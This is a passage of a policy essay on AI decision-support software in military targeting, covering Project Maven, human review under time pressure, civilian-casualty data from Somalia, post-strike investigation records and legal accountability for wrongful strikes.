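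The enemy may also set the pace. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps while it helped Ukraine, told Manson that America's adversaries would leave it no choice about automation. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael gave senators the example of a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, which is too soon for a committee to review the shot. The argument also has some force for a planned strike on a depot, even though the attacker usually chooses the hour, because a slow campaign gives the enemy time to scatter its launchers, and those that survive can kill people.

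Sorting material faster can also free analysts for harder cases. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Terrill reports that Maven now helps process about 6 million pages of text a day, which would take more than 8,000 people reading a page a minute for 12 hours. Kraus describes an early raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage, so the analysts it freed also had many detections to check.

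### What critics say speed does to review

Critics worry most that people will stop checking. GZERO Media recounts Manson's story of an army artillery targeter who distrusted Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. One soldier's story can't show how common this is, but it is what we would expect from research on automation bias. Fecteau, who argues that people remain central to targeting, also warns that they may increasingly confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it.

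Another objection applies even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people did. Kraus notes that efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes. Suppose a force used to make 100 strikes a day and got 4 per cent of them wrong. With better software it makes 500 a day and gets 2 per cent wrong. The error rate has halved, but wrongful strikes have risen from 4 a day to 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the 400 extra strikes achieved, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

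Critics told members of Congress in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of the five represented the Pentagon or a contractor, so the hearing was poor evidence of how fast reviewers actually work. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported a letter in which Democratic lawmakers expressed concern that the Pentagon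 had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

Fecteau and the critics are partly talking about different steps. Finding the truck in 1 minute instead of 10 benefits everyone except the enemy. The same software can also cut the time a person spends on the evidence from 30 minutes to 3, but that is a different change. The Pentagon could resolve part of the dispute by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran, with separate figures for prepared targets and new ones.

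### Ways to protect the time for review

The most direct remedy is to cap the daily number of strikes according to how many reviewers are available. With 20 reviewers each working 12 hours and spending 30 minutes on a check, the cap would be 480, and it would drop if some of them fell ill. Staff could get around the cap by changing what counts as one target, since a compound of ten buildings can be one entry or ten. A daily cap also doesn't prevent a rush. If ten reviewers are on shift and 200 nominations arrive together, clearing them takes ten hours, so the commander must keep some reviewers free for urgent cases. Delaying a strike to stay under the cap is also risky, because a launcher left until the next day may fire in the meantime. Leaders who want an overwhelming first day will be tempted to lift the cap.

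Adding reviewers avoids that drawback. A commander who kept even a tenth of the 2003 staff, about 200 people, as reviewers would have 144 minutes of staff time for each of 1,000 targets. But trained targeting staff are scarce, and more analysts don't help if another specialist is the bottleneck. Two lawyers who spend five minutes on each target can clear only 288 in a day. The number of people proposing targets may also grow faster than the number checking them. Terrill reports that an October 2026 agreement opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, which could bring in more nominations without adding reviewers. A commander might also respond to a larger staff by lengthening the target list, which would leave the time per target unchanged.

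Sorting cases by risk makes better use of the people a force already has. With 1,000 targets, 20 reviewers could spend 5 minutes on each of 800 simple cases and 52 on each of the 200 most doubtful. This fails when the record that makes a case look simple is wrong. The Minab school's outdated label, for instance, could have put it among the simple cases. It is safer to sort by the age of the last observation, the number of independent sources and the distance to the nearest homes, especially if some of that information comes from outside the database.

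Reviewers should also give a full check to a random sample of the quick cases. Checking 40 of the 800 for 30 minutes each would cut the time for each doubtful case from 52 minutes to 47. If 8 of the 800 are wrong, the sample has about a one in three chance of including at least one of them. Over a week of similar days, that chance rises to about 94 per cent. Reviewers would probably discover the faulty sorting, but by then forces could have struck dozens of wrong targets.

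A force can also keep fast approval for situations that it defines in advance, as with the Patriot's auto-fire mode. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Aegis air-defence system has had a similar function since the 1980s. Fast approval suits incoming missiles because waiting is plainly dangerous and few civilian objects behave like missiles, although the Vincennes and Patriot accidents show that crews and software can still make mistakes. The definition has to stay narrow, and "imminent threat" would be too broad. Central Command used that phrase for the locations it was prioritising in the first two days of the Iran campaign, when it struck more than 1,250 targets, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. The phrase came from a press statement, not an approval rule, but its use there shows how many planned strikes it could cover. A better rule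 would name the type of target, the area and the hour at which fast approval ends, and would require staff to report how many strikes used it.

Whatever mixture a commander chooses, the queue of targets awaiting review will sometimes grow too long, and staff need to know beforehand what to do when it does. If unreviewed targets have to wait, a shortage of reviewers slows the campaign, and the commander will soon hear about it. If strikes go ahead after a shorter check, the campaign keeps its pace, and the shortage may stay hidden until someone investigates a strike that went wrong.

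## Examining the strike afterwards and holding people to account

An investigation starts only if somebody suspects that a strike went wrong. After the bombing of the bus yard, an analyst compares satellite pictures and sees a collapsed workshop and burnt-out vehicles. The bomb hit the intended building and did the expected damage, so the analyst might record "missile repair depot destroyed". The pictures don't show that the depot had moved a year earlier.

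### Assessment as a check on the model

Assessors then look beyond the building to the missile force as a whole, and they might notice that the enemy is repairing missile trucks as fast as before. This could mean that the building wasn't a repair depot, or that the enemy has a second one. Assessors therefore also have to work out what the building was, relying on evidence that the planners didn't use.

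The answer affects the next recommendation. A deployed language model doesn't learn from a strike by itself, but the records people write afterwards become part of its input. If the analyst records the strike as a success, the model may treat that as proof that the yard was a depot and propose bombing similar yards. If the analyst records the error, staff can correct the entry, recheck other targets based on the same old report, and add the case to their tests.

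The official account of a strike can remain wrong for a year or more. After a strike near El Buur, Somalia, on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that a woman and a child had died, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter had accepted a lift in the truck, and the task force mistook them for an adult male (The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike*, 2023). It is unclear whether AI played any part, but during that year anyone measuring accuracy by the official result would have counted the strike as correct.

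Investigators often lack the evidence to find such errors. The Intercept cites a review of 228 American investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which found that investigators visited the site in 16 per cent of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent. AFRICOM assessed 37 reports of civilian harm in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. It said that it couldn't reach some areas and had other ways to assess the claims. If 40 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target and investigators detect 10 of them, the recorded error rate will be 1 per cent when the true rate is 4 per cent.

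AFRICOM has declined to accept that its strikes near Jamaame, Somalia, in November 2025 killed civilians, because the information did not meet its "preponderance of evidence" standard, which means more likely than not (UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*). That standard is reasonable for accepting responsibility but too high for correcting a model. Even a 30 per cent chance that a target was wrong is a good reason to recheck other targets that staff chose in the same way.

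Finding an error also does not oblige anyone to stop. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of an American rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. After the bus-yard strike, even pausing only the use of the model's site descriptions would give staff time to check the other targets that depended on them.

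### A record of the decision

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When an Airwars reporter and The Independent asked whether AI was to blame, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether Moore's remark covered this strike (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

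The spokesperson may have meant only that nobody could match the strike to Moore's remark. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and says they haven't covered the technology used to select targets, so the answer might not have been in those files either. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts a standard notice on intelligence products that AI generates. An investigator who saw such a notice on the bus-yard brief would learn that AI was involved, but not whether it supplied the word "depot" or corrected the spelling.

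To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need much more:

| What to keep | What it could reveal about the bus yard |
|---|---|
| The model's version and settings | Which other briefs the same version wrote |
| The records it read, as they stood that day | Whether it had access to the old report's date or the bus company's registration |
| Its standing instructions and each question from staff | Whether anyone asked only for ways to strike, or mentioned an eager commander |
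| Its answer and what each person's screen showed | Whether the date was in the brief or two clicks away |
| Every change, objection and refusal | Whether an analyst deleted a doubt, or an earlier reviewer rejected the yard |
| The times, including which documents people opened | Whether the officer had 20 seconds or 20 minutes, and looked at the old report |

Staff must save the model's original answer, because asking the model again later can't reliably recover what it wrote or why. For an agent, the log should include every search it ran and every tool it used.

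Keeping a full log carries risks. A spy who stole it would learn how the force chooses targets, and officers who expect lawyers to read every remark may stop voicing doubts. A force could restrict access and promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report. The promise would encourage candour but might also protect someone whose mistake was careless.

Without a record of what people saw, experts can disagree about an accident for decades. Kahn and colleagues argue that the combat system on the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Crootof writes that the system marked the aircraft with a fighter's icon and that the crew deferred to it despite contrary data. The crew showed algorithm aversion in the first account and automation bias in the second, so the remedies would be nearly opposite.

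### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) investigates how an earlier form of AI support affected civilians. The article, published in November 2026 by The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars, examines alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's arrival, which Katrina Manson's reporting dates to December 2017. Maven was then image-recognition software without a language model. The counts come from Airwars, which uses military statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and internal documents.

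Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

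Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike, which could reflect worse targeting or chance. The last row of the table is based on about 9 harmful strikes before and 31 after. A gap as wide as the one in that row would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

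The death counts probably include some weakly supported claims. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007. That range covers only incidents that the military confirmed or that Airwars rated "fair", a grade that requires at least two credible sources. Unless Airwars has since revised its records, the comparison must also include incidents below that grade. Better local reporting may also have raised the later count.

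The article contains no Pentagon response, according to Bot Mutiny. A Palantir spokesperson told its reporters that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. AFRICOM has confirmed five deaths over the whole campaign, far fewer than Airwars' count. General Stephen Townsend, who later led AFRICOM, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' assertions were often "unsupported by fact". Outsiders can no longer compare their figures for new strikes, because AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates in spring 2025 (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia*, 2026).

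### Whether Maven caused the rise

The study can't support a causal claim because it compares one country before and after a change, and other things changed there too. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The strongest rival explanation is the change in American rules. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which meant the military no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that AFRICOM then carried out strikes it would previously have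 ruled out.

These changes began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes months of looser rules. American forces carried out 14 air strikes in 2016. Airwars' count of 64 for the two years before Maven also includes attacks that the military hasn't confirmed, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the increase seems to have begun before Maven arrived.

Strikes rose to 124 in 2025, nearly double the previous record of 63 in 2019, after a directive from Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to approve them. AFRICOM's spokesperson linked the rise to the directive. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review of 884 air operations in those countries, which also links civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept.

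Maven may still have contributed. Looser rules produce more strikes only if staff can find enough targets, and Maven's purpose was to find them faster. In a 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. This is much clearer evidence of AI influencing a strike than the Somali totals, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

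A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, in the same months and against similar targets. Only the Pentagon could supply a list of the strikes that used Maven, because their number remains secret, as Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article.

### The search for evidence that AI reduced harm

One can reasonably argue that AI support should save civilians, because misidentification is a common cause of civilian harm and software can compare a suspected target with far more records than an analyst can. Manson says in an interview reposted by techyes that many of Maven's military users wanted to reduce civilian harm. Supporters claim the software reduces it by distinguishing targets better, according to IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

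However, no public figures show that such software has reduced civilian harm. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. The Australian Army Research Centre also reported no evidence that "vision AI", which labels objects on a screen, reduces error or improves ethical decisions. Few researchers have tested such software, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it has no benefit.

Casualty counts would also miss part of any benefit from the software. If it had found the bus company and an officer had cancelled the strike, the drivers would have survived and Airwars would have recorded no deaths. Records of refused targets could help count such cases, if someone later checked what each place was. Decision records would therefore be as useful to Palantir and the Pentagon as to their critics.

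### Who can answer for a wrong strike

Suppose investigators have a complete log of the bus-yard strike and find no sign of malice. An analyst had confirmed the model's description, and the officer approved the brief without opening the old report. The commander allowed two minutes for each target, and the supplier designed a screen that left out the date. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

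The people involved, the supplier and the state could each face different consequences. A criminal court needs proof of one person's state of mind, whereas a commander can reprimand an officer for poor work. The supplier might lose its contract, but Crootof points out that the government indemnifies military contractors against product liability, so the losses from defects fall on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. A state can apologise and pay compensation. Al-Rawi's brother says the family got the letter but no payment. In the El Buur case, the Pentagon's investigation found that the task force had followed standard procedures, and nobody was punished.

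Following the software's recommendation would not excuse the officer, just as following orders would not. But if the officer had neither the information nor the power to challenge the target, responsibility might move up the chain of command. An article in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, raises the question of where it would stop.

The rule of command responsibility comes from Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and from customary law. It makes commanders criminally responsible if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing or about to commit war crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in their power to prevent the crimes or punish those responsible. Commanders are also directly responsible for crimes they order.

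A language model can't commit a crime, so this rule applies only if the people using the model commit one. If officers knowingly approved strikes on civilian sites and the commander ignored reports that they were doing so, the commander could be guilty too. In the bus-yard case, the subordinates may have made only an honest mistake, but the commander could still have breached Article 57 by setting a pace that left no time for feasible checks.

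A commander who has read three reports of strikes based on outdated entries can hardly claim not to have known it could happen again. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that failing to seek such information does not by itself make a commander liable. Commanders who never collect these reports may therefore be legally safer, which is a good reason to make collecting them compulsory.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

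In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict what they will do and their operators can't fully control it, so he thought nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the harm. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. With decision-support software, a person approves the strike, so there is at least somebody to question. But each person in the bus-yard case might have made only a small, understandable mistake, and no single mistake would seem to deserve punishment for all the drivers' deaths.

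The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the nearest human operator will take too much of the blame when a complex system fails. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, although an indicator light had made a valve appear closed when it was stuck open.

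The officer who clicks "approve" could easily end up in that position. The officer's name is on the order, but the date was missing because of design and staffing decisions that few outsiders will see. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to make a named person accountable for each strike could increase this risk, unless that person can open the evidence and slow the queue. Officials attributed the Minab strike to "human error in wartime", as Klare relates, but they didn't identify who had erred or who had set the pace.

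### The reply from existing law

The legal reply to the responsibility gap is that only people and states have duties in an attack, so software can't relieve them of those duties. Banner & Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which states that the rules on conducting attacks "impose obligations on persons". The legal reply is right about duties. The analyst had to do everything feasible to verify the yard, whether or not a model had described it.

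Even after a strike is examined, nobody may face consequences. Crootof accepts that criminal law should not punish people for war crimes if nobody acted wilfully, and that states are not legally responsible without a wrongful act. But she argues that these otherwise sound limits leave a loophole for accidents. How large the loophole is depends on how courts interpret the law. The tribunal that convicted Galić counted recklessness as wilful, but not mere negligence. A state can also breach its duty to verify a target even when none of its officers has committed a crime. Even then, a victim's family may find no court that will hear their claim.

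Crootof therefore proposes compensating civilians for wartime accidents. This would give victims formal recognition and governments another reason to be careful, though it wouldn't prevent war crimes. Paying without proof of individual guilt might also make it easier for officers to explain what went wrong. Someone would still have to establish that the strike had harmed the claimant, so poor assessments would limit this scheme too.

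### The Australian unit procedures

The Cove article that described the 2.47 a.m. strike proposes five procedures that Australian units could try before Defence issues a common standard:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for the origin of the data. The commander acknowledges each before authorising a strike.
- Staff tag a recommendation if the data come from a partner or an unknown source, or if someone recently updated the model. The tag doesn't stop the strike but changes what staff must document and when they must review it.
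- A second authority must approve strikes above a set level of expected harm, or those that a partner's system recommends.
- The legal officer asks five questions, including whether staff can identify the target lawfully without relying on the AI and what they would ask if they had ten more seconds.
- A review after each AI-derived strike records the model, the confidence score, the evidence that staff used to verify the target, and any data flag. A higher headquarters combines these reviews.

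With these records, an Australian investigator could establish whether AI had recommended the strike and, if so, which model. Central Command's spokesperson couldn't say this about the strike that killed al-Rawi. The question about independent verification is the most valuable, because an honest answer for the bus yard would have been that staff had only the old report and a picture of large vehicles.

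The records wouldn't show how the model reached its recommendation. None of the procedures explicitly requires staff to save the model's instructions, the records it read, what the screen showed, or the options the model left out. The review also starts only after a strike, so targets that people refused could go unrecorded. A language model may give no confidence score, and reviewers can use a spoken exchange only if someone recorded it. The article leaves the forms to individual units, so their records may be hard to combine.

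Another problem is that the legal officer in the 2.47 a.m. account has only thirty seconds, or six seconds for each question and its answer. Under that pressure, people may learn to recite the right replies. Software could automatically save the model's version, inputs, screens and times, so that people had to record only their independent evidence and reasons.

When an ally supplies the model, much of this information may be on the ally's servers. Australia would need to secure access before deploying, because a commander can't show an Australian court a log that another country refuses to share. Units must also keep their own files long after the first review. AFRICOM took a year to admit the deaths near El Buur, and Maven's part in the Barisha strike became public only after seven years.
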